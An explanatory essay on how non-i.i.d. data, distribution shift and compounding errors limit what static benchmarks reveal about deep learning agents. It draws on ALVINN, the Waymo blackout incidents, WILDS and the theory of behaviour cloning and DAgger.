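# Why non-i.i.d. data and interaction matter for the robustness of deep learning: static benchmarks and agents that act

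## The i.i.d. assumption and the argument against relying on it

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are programs with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers until the program's outputs match a set of examples. A network is robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from those it was trained in. Much of the theory about when to expect robustness, and much of the everyday practice of measuring it, assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This assumption is often close enough for a program that labels photographs, but it fits less well for one that drives a car, operates a computer or keeps up a long conversation, because the program's actions partly determine what it has to deal with next.

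A deck of cards shows what the term means. Draw a card from a shuffled deck, write it down, put it back, shuffle and draw again. These draws are i.i.d.: each comes from the same 52 cards, and no draw affects another. If you keep the drawn cards in your pocket, independence goes, since one king in the pocket makes the next king less likely. If somebody swaps in a different deck halfway through, the draws may still be independent, but the later ones no longer have the same distribution as the earlier ones. (Fairness has nothing to do with it. A deck with six kings gives perfectly good i.i.d. draws.)

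Machine learning relies on the i.i.d. assumption most visibly in testing. A large network can memorise its training examples, so high accuracy on them does not show that it will do well on others. Developers set part of the data aside, train the network on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that the field depends on. A benchmark applies the same split publicly, with a shared test set on which model builders compete. A benchmark is static if it scores answers to a fixed set of inputs and nothing the system outputs changes a later input.

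Why should a score on held-out cases predict anything about new ones? For the same reason that an opinion poll works. The quantity of interest is the share of all the cases in some population that the network gets right, and nobody can observe that directly. The share it gets right in the test set is an average over a sample, and averages over independent draws settle towards the population value as the sample grows. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 puts a number on how fast. For *n* test cases and a margin *t*:

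P( |measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

With the right-hand side set to 0.05 and *n* to 10,000, the margin *t* is 0.0136. So if a network scores 92% on 10,000 independent cases, its true accuracy lies between about 90.6% and 93.4%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* uses the one-sided form of the inequality, which bounds the error in only one direction, and gives roughly 15,000 cases for a margin of one percentage point. The two-sided form used above requires about 18,400.

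The bound does not depend on the size of the network or the difficulty of the task, which is why the held-out test became the standard way to measure performance. It holds only if the network is fixed before anyone looks at its test results, the test cases are independent, and they come from the same distribution as the cases of interest. Researchers break the first condition when they use one test set repeatedly. With 20 models, each carrying a 5% risk of a misleading score, the bound no longer limits the chance that at least one score misleads. A fresh test set fixes this, but more data does not fix a mismatch in distribution. Ten million test cases from the wrong distribution would measure the network's accuracy on that distribution to within 0.04 percentage points, but its accuracy on the cases of interest could differ by far more.

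### A car that steers from camera images

An agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions, each of which can change what it observes next. One example is a car with a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network that turns each image into a steering angle. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action; in the car, the network is the policy. A trajectory is the alternating sequence of observations and actions in one run, here the images and steering angles from one drive, and the horizon is the number of steps in it. At 25 images a second, a drive of a minute and a half has a horizon of 2,250 steps. A photograph classifier has a horizon of one because it makes a single prediction per run.

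Engineers can test this car in two ways. In an open-loop test, they record a human driver's trip, feed the images to the network, and compare each steering angle it outputs with the one the human chose. The network's outputs don't move the car, so image 501 is the same whatever the network outputs for image 500. In a closed-loop test, the outputs steer a real or simulated car, so image 501 shows the view from wherever the output for image 500 has put the car. The open-loop test is a static benchmark. It is cheap, safe and exactly repeatable, which are good reasons for its popularity.

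ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), the first well-known neural network to steer a road vehicle, was tested both on simulated pictures and in real driving. This small network, built at Carnegie Mellon University, took a coarse video image and a laser range image and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads (*ALVINN*, 1988). On new simulated pictures, its answer was within two units of the correct direction about 90% of the time. It then steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather.

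It is hard to predict the second of those results from the first. If the 10% of larger misses are scattered evenly along the path, the van drifts a little, the next image shows the drift, and a correct output steers it back. If they all fall on one bend, the van leaves the path and goes into the trees. The open-loop test gives a score of 90% in both cases.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument against relying on static scores for agents generalises from this example. Written out, it runs:

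1. A test score predicts performance in use only if the cases met in use come from the same distribution as the test cases.
2. An agent's own actions, and the responses of people to them, change the cases it meets.
3. Neural networks make more errors on cases unlike those they were trained on.
4. Neither the agent nor its surroundings correct those errors quickly enough to stop them adding up.

Conclusion: a static score can overstate how well an agent will perform in use, or rank two agents in the wrong order.

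Premise 1, read strictly, claims too much. Hoeffding's inequality shows that a score is a good estimate *if* the distributions match, but not that it is a bad one if they differ. A network may do just as well on the new cases, but the inequality no longer guarantees that the score is a good estimate, so one needs another kind of evidence. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes dependence within the training data, where the measured error may approach the true error more slowly or never, from a change between old and new data, where the measured error is no longer an estimate of the error of interest.

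An experiment in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) shows how badly a score can mislead once the guarantee no longer holds. The paper studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The researchers built a "replay agent" that repeats a recorded sequence of actions without using what is on the screen. On benchmarks where the computer starts in the same state every time, it had a higher success rate than the corresponding frontier model. On their own benchmark, DigiWorld, which changes the data, the visual theme and the state of the interface for each evaluation, its success rate fell to near zero because the recorded clicks no longer landed on the right buttons. The researchers call the fixed-start benchmarks "static" because the environment does not vary, but in the terms used above they are closed-loop tests, because the agent's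 clicks take effect. To satisfy premise 1, a test that lets an agent act must also vary the starting situations as they would vary in use. The replay agent is a deliberately extreme case, but a real agent's score may also come partly from replaying memorized actions if its training data included the test's trajectories.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, since an agent is a system whose actions can change what it observes. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists three ways the distribution of an agent's observations can change: the agent acts on its environment, other agents act on that environment too, and the agent is still learning and so reaches places it had not visited before. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training or test data and that of the cases met in use. The shift is policy-induced when the agent's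 own actions cause it.

Data can also shift because people act on a model's predictions. A model trained on past data may predict congestion on a network link very well, but once the operator uses its predictions to reroute traffic, they stop being true. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives this as a case that its own guarantees do not cover. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines the "train-test-deploy gap" as the divergence between a policy's expected total reward under the historical distribution and its expected total reward under the distribution that arises once the policy is in use. Because the second distribution depends on the policy, two competing policies do not face the same cases, and the more capable one may cause the larger shift.

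None of this determines how large the gap is. If a car keeps to its lane, its view is almost exactly what the human driver saw, so premise 2 is true of that car but harmless, and the problem starts only with premise 3.

Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a lane-keeping example. The people who collect driving data are good drivers who stay near the centre of the lane, so every image in the data set is taken from there. A network trained on these images will sooner or later make a small mistake and drift, and the camera will then show the road from a position absent from the training data. The network's next output is typically worse, so the car drifts further and the images look even less like the training images. The tutorial does not measure this effect. Pomerleau had already seen something like premise 3 on the road, in a case that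 did not require feedback. When he trained ALVINN on simulated roads with gentler curves than the real one, the network would "become confused" at a sharp curve.

The same example shows how a static test can rank two systems in the wrong order. One network could copy the human's steering almost perfectly from the lane centre but output nonsense from the lane's edge, while another could be slightly inaccurate everywhere but always steer back towards the middle. The first would score better on the recorded images because they include no view from the edge, but the second would be safer on the road. Testing on a larger recording of the same kind of driving would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

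### Where the argument came from, and where it is weakest

Pomerleau identified the problem before anyone had proved a theorem about it. At the end of the 1988 paper, he considered training ALVINN on real images while a person drove. He warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

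By 1991 Pomerleau had built that system. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that the network could learn a road in about five minutes of watching a human driver, but that naive training had two faults. The driver never strayed, so the network saw no examples of recovery. And a long straight stretch produced many nearly identical images in a row, which would teach the network to steer straight ahead and "forget" what it knew about curves. The second fault is a failure of independence, and it arises even if the network never steers the vehicle.

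To supply the missing examples of recovery, his software made 14 more images from each camera image, shifted left or right in steps of 25 centimetres so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place. It adjusted the human's steering direction to suit each one. To reduce repetition, he kept a store of 200 road scenes. In each cycle, 15 new scenes replaced the ten on which the network already had the lowest error and five others chosen at random. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, for up to half a mile, on a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway.

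The theory followed almost twenty years later. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) considered policies that learn by copying an expert. They observed that such a policy influences the inputs on which it will later be tested, so the data are not i.i.d., although researchers usually treated the problem as ordinary supervised learning with i.i.d. data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) extended the point to sequential prediction problems in general, where future observations depend on earlier predictions. Both papers prove that the expected number of mistakes, or a bound on it, can grow with the square of the horizon.

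Premise 4 is the most disputed of the four because of the word "can". The other premises are broad statements about statistics and networks, but whether premise 4 holds depends on the task. It may be true of a car on a mountain road and false of the same car in an empty car park. Ross and colleagues describe the exception themselves. They ask how much harm a single wrong action does if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could return to familiar situations within a few steps, the harm stays small however long the run, and a policy that seldom errs in the situations it reaches by itself accumulates mistakes only in proportion to the horizon.

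The condition has two parts that are easy to confuse. Whether an expert *could* recover depends on the road and the car, while whether the network *will* recover depends on its training. ALVINN's shifted images are an early example of engineers deliberately making premise 4 false. Help can also come from outside the network, since a user who notices that an assistant has opened the wrong file will often tell it so. But a user may also miss the mistake and build the next three requests on it, and then the errors add up.

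## Data that are not i.i.d. even when nothing acts

A program that labels photographs has no effect on the next photograph, but its data can still break the i.i.d. assumption in two ways. If the examples depend on one another, the test score is less precise than it looks, though still right on average. If the distribution changes between testing and use, the score can be badly wrong. An agent such as a self-driving car faces both problems, in addition to any that its own actions cause.

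### How 10,000 frames can carry the information of 66

Suppose engineers test a pedestrian detector on 500 frames from each of 20 recorded drives, and it gets 90% of the 10,000 frames right. If the frames were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. But frames from the same drive often share conditions, so a drive in heavy rain may be hard for the detector throughout, while one on a clear morning may be easy.

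Let ρ be the correlation between the detector's results on two frames from the same drive. It is 0 if success on one frame is no guide to success on another, and 1 if the detector gets each drive either entirely right or entirely wrong. Now add up the scores for one drive of *m* frames. Each frame contributes its own variance σ², and each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of frames contributes a covariance ρσ². The total is *m*σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where independent frames would give only *m*σ². Survey statisticians call the extra factor the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, carries it over to tests of such models. Dividing the number of frames *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would measure accuracy equally well:

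effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.3 = 150.7, so the 10,000 frames are about as informative as 66 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.3 to about 3.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 83% to 97%. Taking more frames from each drive with a faster camera would hardly help, because 20 drives cannot give an effective sample size above 20/0.3, or about 67. Forty drives of 250 frames would double the effective sample size to about 132, with the same number of frames to label.

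The 0.3 is an assumption, but real tests show effects of this kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors that ignore grouping with ones that account for it, on language-model tests where several questions concern one passage or translate one problem. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, accounting for groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, a factor of 3.05, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On MGSM, which poses each school maths problem in ten languages, the factor was 1.88, implying a ρ of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10, so knowing that questions come in groups is not enough to predict the size of the correction.

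The correction is also unreliable when there are few groups, because 20 drives are too few to estimate reliably how much drives differ. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the customary minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, a significance test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the usual confidence intervals fail on small tests with grouped questions, even with standard errors designed for groups. So the 3.7 points in the example may well be too optimistic.

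All of this assumes that the developers kept each drive whole when they split their data. If they shuffle the frames first, nearly identical neighbours end up in both the training and test sets, and the detector can score well by memorising them. The score is then too high as well as imprecise.

### Copies of one model fail together

Dependence matters after testing too, because a company that deploys a model usually deploys many copies of it. In a fleet of 800 driverless cars, each with a 1% chance of getting stuck on a given day, an average of eight get stuck per day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is about 2.8 cars, and a day with 20 stuck cars is very rare. If the correlation between any two cars is 0.3, the average is still eight but the standard deviation is about 44. Most days pass without trouble, but on a few days a large part of the fleet stops at once. The failure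 rate per car is 1% in both cases, so a city can't tell from that rate whether to expect such days.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, stopped at darkened traffic lights. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike", a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

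The Voice, a San Francisco news site, reports 1,593 stoppages, based on data that Waymo gave to the California Public Utilities Commission. The count covers stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, instead reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking stoppages for cars. Its report on a city hearing in March 2026 adds that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo apologised at the hearing. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the state's Department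 of Motor Vehicles and the Utilities Commission both said they were looking into the incident, and the department said it was writing rules for remote drivers.

According to Waymo, the cars could handle a dark signal, and most of the trouble came from a shared queue. Cars running the same software encountered the same unusual situation all over the city and sent their questions to the same group of people, so this should not be read as 1,593 wrong outputs from a neural network. Human drivers also encountered the dark lights, but they did not all need an answer from one office before moving.

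At road works, the driving software itself was at fault. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In November the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing among other things three robotaxis that had driven into the same closure on US Route 101. If each car had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a closure, three given cars would all miss it once in a billion times. Cars that share software can all make the same mistake, but one correction also reaches all of them, as when Waymo updated its whole fleet after the blackout. Such corrections can fall short, since the November incidents came after the company had already taken corrective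 action.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The other half of the assumption, that examples come from the same distribution, can fail in several ways. If *x* is the input and *y* is the correct answer, their joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) factors as P(*x*)·P(*y*|*x*) or as P(*y*)·P(*x*|*y*). Researchers name a distribution shift after the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes but P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer images may be used in January, when the images contain snow and heavy coats, but a person in a coat is still a pedestrian. Training on more varied images can fix the problem, and unlabelled images from the new season are enough to detect the shift.

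In label shift, P(*y*) changes but P(*x*|*y*) does not. For example, a program might flag 90% of the X-rays of sick patients and 10% of those of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, 90% of its flags are correct. In a screening programme where 1% are sick, only about 8% of its flags are correct, even though the X-rays in each group look the same as before and the program's overall accuracy is still 90%. If the developers know the new share of sick patients, they can correct for it without retraining the network.

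In concept shift, P(*y*|*x*) changes, so the same input has a new correct answer. A red light at an empty junction looks much the same in Los Angeles and New York City, but drivers may generally turn right on red in Los Angeles and not in New York City. A model can't learn this difference from the old data or from new images without labels, so someone has to supply new labels.

Real shifts seldom come in pure form. A new hospital may use a different stain on its tissue slides and also see more cancer.

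In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten data sets with the kinds of distribution shift that occur in practice and trained standard networks on each. The table shows results for four of the data sets. All scores are percentages, but the metric depends on the task.

| Task | What changes | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A hospital absent from training | 93.2 | 70.3 |
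| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Spotting toxic comments | Worst-served demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Completing program code | Code repositories absent from training | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Drops like these support premise 3, that networks make more errors on unfamiliar cases, but a lower score may only mean that the new cases are harder. For the satellite images, the researchers trained a comparison network on a mixture that included images from the new period and tested it on the same distribution as the first network. It reached 48.6%, so difficulty alone does not explain the first network's 32.3%. The 93.2% for the tissue slides comes from the familiar hospitals, so it cannot rule out that the new hospital's slides are simply harder. But when the researchers moved one slide from the new hospital into the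 training data, accuracy on that hospital's other slides rose clearly, so difficulty is not the whole explanation there either.

*WILDS* also does not show how common such drops are, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets where accuracy fell a lot. They list other real shifts that did no appreciable harm, including a change of location in recognizing objects in driving images. Premise 3 is therefore true of some shifts but not others, and knowing that the place or year has changed is not enough to tell which.

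The three training methods tested, all designed for robustness, did little to close the gaps. One of them, Group DRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest error, raised the score on toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. But on most of the other data sets, none of the three did better than ordinary training, and some did much worse.

### Accuracy on the line

If every network loses accuracy on the new cases but their ranking stays the same, a developer who picked the best scorer on the old test has still picked the right network. John Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the ranking holds surprisingly often. They evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each as a point, with accuracy before a shift on one axis and accuracy after it on the other.

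For many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. R², the share of the variation in one score that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNet-V2, a test set built to imitate the original test set of the ImageNet photo collection, and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images from *WILDS*. Changing the size of the network, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but seldom off it. The lines are straight only after the accuracies are rescaled with the probit, which converts each accuracy into a position on a bell curve and so stretches out differences near 100%.

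A simple model in the paper shows how this can come about. Picture two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and pushes the centres in some random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, with Φ⁻¹ standing for the probit,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

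and the approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier at 99% falls to about 95%, one at 95% to about 87%, and one at 90% to about 82%. All three lose accuracy, and none overtakes another.

Miller and colleagues also report cases where the pattern fails. On the tissue slides, networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. When the team added plain random noise to small photographs, R² fell to 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. On wildlife pictures from camera traps, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others. Dependence may explain some of the scatter on the slides, since many images come from the same slide or hospital. In an experiment on other images, the team reduced the effective sample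 size of a test set by filling it with altered copies of a few originals. This made the accuracies after the shift more scattered, and far more so than the same change to the training set did.

For shifts of this sort, there is a stronger case that static scores overstate performance than that they rank systems wrongly. Extending this conclusion to agents would require further evidence, because every point in those plots comes from the same two test sets and the theorem requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. The paper notes that the relation can be highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. The condition also fails for agents, even without an adversary, because the situations an agent reaches depend on its own policy. For example, two driving networks that start on the same road may face different test sets ten seconds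 later.

We can tell the two kinds of shift apart by asking whether the change would have happened with the system switched off. Snow would still fall, and New York's traffic rules would be the same. But the car sees the view from the edge of the lane only because it drifted there, and drivers learn to cut in front of cautious robotaxis because the robotaxis are on the road. The San Francisco blackout involved both kinds of shift. The traffic signals would have gone dark without the robotaxis, but the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. He argues that a company that treats each car as independent may have difficulty clearing such a jam, because one car may have to move before the next one can.

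## Errors that change what the agent sees next

A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane causes its own distribution shift, and each mistake can make the next one more likely. Researchers call this compounding error, and it is the standard worry about behaviour cloning, the simplest way to train a policy. In behaviour cloning, engineers record an expert's actions and use ordinary supervised learning to train a network to predict them. Pomerleau trained ALVINN this way.

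Ross and Bagnell showed that the damage can grow with the square of the horizon. Later work has found that it grows only in proportion to the horizon under some conditions and exponentially under others.

### Where the square comes from

In a run of T steps, each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 means something like being off the road. In situations that the expert reaches, the policy being trained (the learner) chooses a different action from the expert on a fraction ε of steps. An open-loop test measures this error rate. How much larger is the total penalty for a run when the learner chooses the actions instead of the expert?

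Imagine that the learner and the expert start in the same place, in identical cars, and meet the same traffic. Until the learner first picks a different action, both cars are in the same situation, so the expert's recordings describe the learner's situation perfectly. Write εₜ for the learner's error rate on the expert's situations at step t. The chance that the learner's first error falls on step t is then at most εₜ. After that, the recordings are no guide to where the learner's car is. In the worst case, each of the T − t + 1 steps from the error onwards costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert. Adding this up over all steps gives

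extra cost ≤ ε₁·T + ε₂·(T − 1) + … + ε_T·1

No weight in this sum is larger than T, and the error rates add up to Tε because ε is their average. So

extra cost ≤ T · Tε = T²ε

One factor of T counts the chances to go wrong, and the other counts the steps that a single error can spoil.

The sum also depends on when errors occur, which an average error rate does not capture. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, the learner matches the expert on 99.9% of recorded steps. If all its errors fall on the first step, one run in ten goes wrong from the start and the expected cost is 10, which equals T²ε. If the errors are spread evenly and never repaired, the expected cost is about 4.9. If they all fall on the last step, it is 0.1. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) derives a similar weighting in a different way. It bounds the gap between the situations the learner visits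 and those the expert visits by a sum in which each disagreement counts in proportion to the number of steps remaining.

Suppose the learner errs with probability 0.01 at each step until its first error, and every step from that error onwards has a loss of 1. Step t has zero loss only if the learner has made no errors in the first t steps, so its expected loss is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Over 100 steps, these expected losses add up to about 37. If the learner recovered from each error before the next step, the expected total would be 100 × 0.01 = 1. The table gives the same calculation for other horizons.

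| Steps (T) | Each error repaired at once | First error never repaired | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

Between 10 and 100 steps, the total loss from unrepaired errors rises 70-fold, fairly close to the 100-fold rise that quadratic growth would give. Between 100 and 1,000 steps it rises only 24-fold, because almost every run has already failed and no step can add more than 1 to the loss. The growth is therefore roughly quadratic only for short runs and accurate learners, where Tε is well below 1. Beyond that point the quadratic bound still holds but adds no information, since the loss over 1,000 steps cannot exceed 1,000 anyway.

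Errors can also cancel by luck. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous answer. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

or about 29 for 100 steps and an ε of 0.01. The formula fits a sequence with two possible values, where one slip makes all later answers wrong until another slip happens to make them right again. The cost is a little lower than 37, but in a very long run such a program is wrong half the time.

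### An error rate of 1% that becomes 37%

In the example with unrepaired errors, the learner errs on 1% of steps in the expert's situations but on 37% of steps in its own runs. Policy-induced shift causes this difference. Behaviour cloning reduces the error rate in the expert's situations without measuring the rate in the learner's own runs.

Ross and colleagues therefore prove a bound that uses the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself. Call this rate ε′. The bound also needs a number for recoverability. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, so that a small u means a forgiving task. Then

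extra cost ≤ u · T · ε′

This follows from comparing runs in which the learner drives the first k of T steps and the expert drives the rest. Raising k by one changes who chooses a single action. That matters only if the two would choose differently, which happens at an average rate of ε′, and it then adds at most u to the total cost because the expert drives from the next step on. Raising k from 0 to T turns the expert's run into the learner's in T such changes, so the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε′.

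If an expert could have repaired every error in the example immediately, u is 1 and the bound is 100 × 0.37 = 37, equal to the run's total cost. So a learner that never learned to recover can still do badly on a task where errors are easy to repair. On a cliff road, a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the run. u can then be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again, even though it uses the learner's own error rate.

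### DAgger

To make ε′ small, the learner needs training examples from its own runs, but it can't produce those runs before it has been trained. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two ways round this. One trains a separate policy for every time step, which is hopeless for long runs. The other, called SMILe, builds up a random mixture of policies, some of them worse than others. Ross and colleagues replaced both with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

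1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and save every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

Researchers call the data from steps 2 and 3 on-policy because they come from situations that the policy being trained reached by itself. Optionally, the expert takes some of the actions in the early rounds, when the policy would otherwise spend most of its time in situations that a better policy would never reach.

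The guarantee compares DAgger with the single policy that, in hindsight, best matches the expert's answers over all N rounds, with error rate ε_N. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of DAgger's policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant. The proof treats each round as a move in a repeated game, in which DAgger chooses a policy before receiving its error rate on the situations that policy brings about. Under suitable conditions, retraining on all past data does almost as well, averaged over the rounds, as the best fixed policy. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so its error rate on its own situations is close to ε_N, and the relay argument turns that rate into a cost.

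This result is limited for deep learning for two reasons. First, the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss can have this shape for a linear controller, but a deep network's loss is generally not convex in its weights. Second, ε_N need not be small. If no policy available to the learner can match the expert in the situations collected, the best policy DAgger can find may still perform poorly.

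Ross and colleagues tested the method on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space where the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert showed the right steering. The learner, a linear controller, set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, while the kart's speed stayed fixed. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 examples.

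The behaviour cloning policy fell no less often when it was trained on more of the expert's laps, because the laps were all much alike and contained hardly any recoveries. The SMILe policy still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15, though the theory might suggest that laps of 1,000 steps need far more rounds. Behaviour cloning did badly even though the game put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall, so that a fall could not spoil the rest of the lap.

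Their experiment with Super Mario Bros. shows the missing examples more plainly. The expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in. With DAgger, the learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert supplied the right button presses and later policies jumped free. These policies covered about 3,000 units per stage on average, out of a full stage length of 4,200 to 4,300.

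DAgger is harder to use than it appears in these games. An unfinished policy has to act, which is dangerous on a public road and a good reason to run the loop in a simulator. An expert also has to judge the situations the policy gets into. Belkhale and colleagues point out that when control switches at random between a person and a robot, the person finds it unnatural and controls the robot less precisely. They cite an alternative that keeps the expert in control and adds noise to the expert's controls during recording, so that the recordings contain small deviations and the expert's corrections of them.

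### When plain copying is enough

Behaviour cloning remains the dominant method in practice, though it should have lost out to methods like DAgger if its errors compounded as badly as the quadratic bound allows. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) concluded in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the theoretical gap between the two approaches came from the analysis.

The main result concerns the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for training language models. The learner assigns a probability to every possible action, and the loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. Summed over a run, these losses equal log(1/q), where q is the probability the learner gave to the expert's entire sequence of actions. Minimising the loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable as whole sequences, even though the loss is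 computed step by step.

Now let q be the chance that a run contains at least one disagreement between learner and expert. A run without any disagreement costs nothing extra, and a run with one costs at most T extra, so the extra cost is at most Tq. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation, q is also the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. So the expert's recordings are enough to estimate q, and no term for distribution shift enters. With n recorded runs and a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's, Foster and colleagues prove that, except with probability δ,

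extra cost ≤ 8T · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs, 100 steps and a δ of 0.05, the right-hand side is 14. Doubling the horizon doubles it, where the older analysis would quadruple it. (If the total reward of a run has a fixed maximum, that maximum replaces T and the horizon drops out altogether.)

The bound T²ε still holds for any given ε. But the older analysis combined it with a worst-case estimate of ε, and the two worst cases cannot occur together. Take 100 runs of 100 steps with an error rate of 1%. If the errors are spread at random, about 63 of the runs contain at least one, and an average of 37 steps per run go wrong if the agent never recovers from an error. If the errors are bunched, one run is wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect, so the average is 1. Quadratic damage requires errors spread over many runs. But if a learner can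 fit whole runs exactly, an error rate as high as the worst case allows comes from errors bunched in a few of them.

Anyone with held-out recordings can compute the share of runs with at least one disagreement as easily as the share of steps with one. For discrete actions, the share of runs is a much better guide to what will happen in use.

The theorem also limits the guarantees possible for methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times T/n. This holds even if the method can consult the expert during its own runs and a single wrong action costs at most 1 once the expert takes over. The difficulty is identifying which of the two policies is the expert's, and watching the learner's mistakes does not help with that. Without further assumptions,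 an interactive expert therefore offers no general improvement over recordings.

#### What the result assumes

The same network must be used at every step, so that the amount to learn does not grow with the horizon. Nearly all practical systems meet this condition. If each step has a separate policy, the error again grows quadratically with the horizon, and DAgger can then reduce that growth.

The expert must also be deterministic, and people often are not. A driver may pass the same obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next. For such experts, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the horizon, even if the learner can query the expert. It grows only linearly if no single action changes the outcome much.

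Above all, the policy class, the set of policies the network could learn, must contain the expert. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert on 1% of steps, training that only minimises the number of mismatches can leave the agent worse than the expert by on the order of T² × 0.01, as in the old bound. Foster and colleagues show that training with the logarithmic loss is less sensitive to this misfit, but only if some policy in the class gives the expert's whole runs high probability, which is a stricter requirement than matching most single steps.

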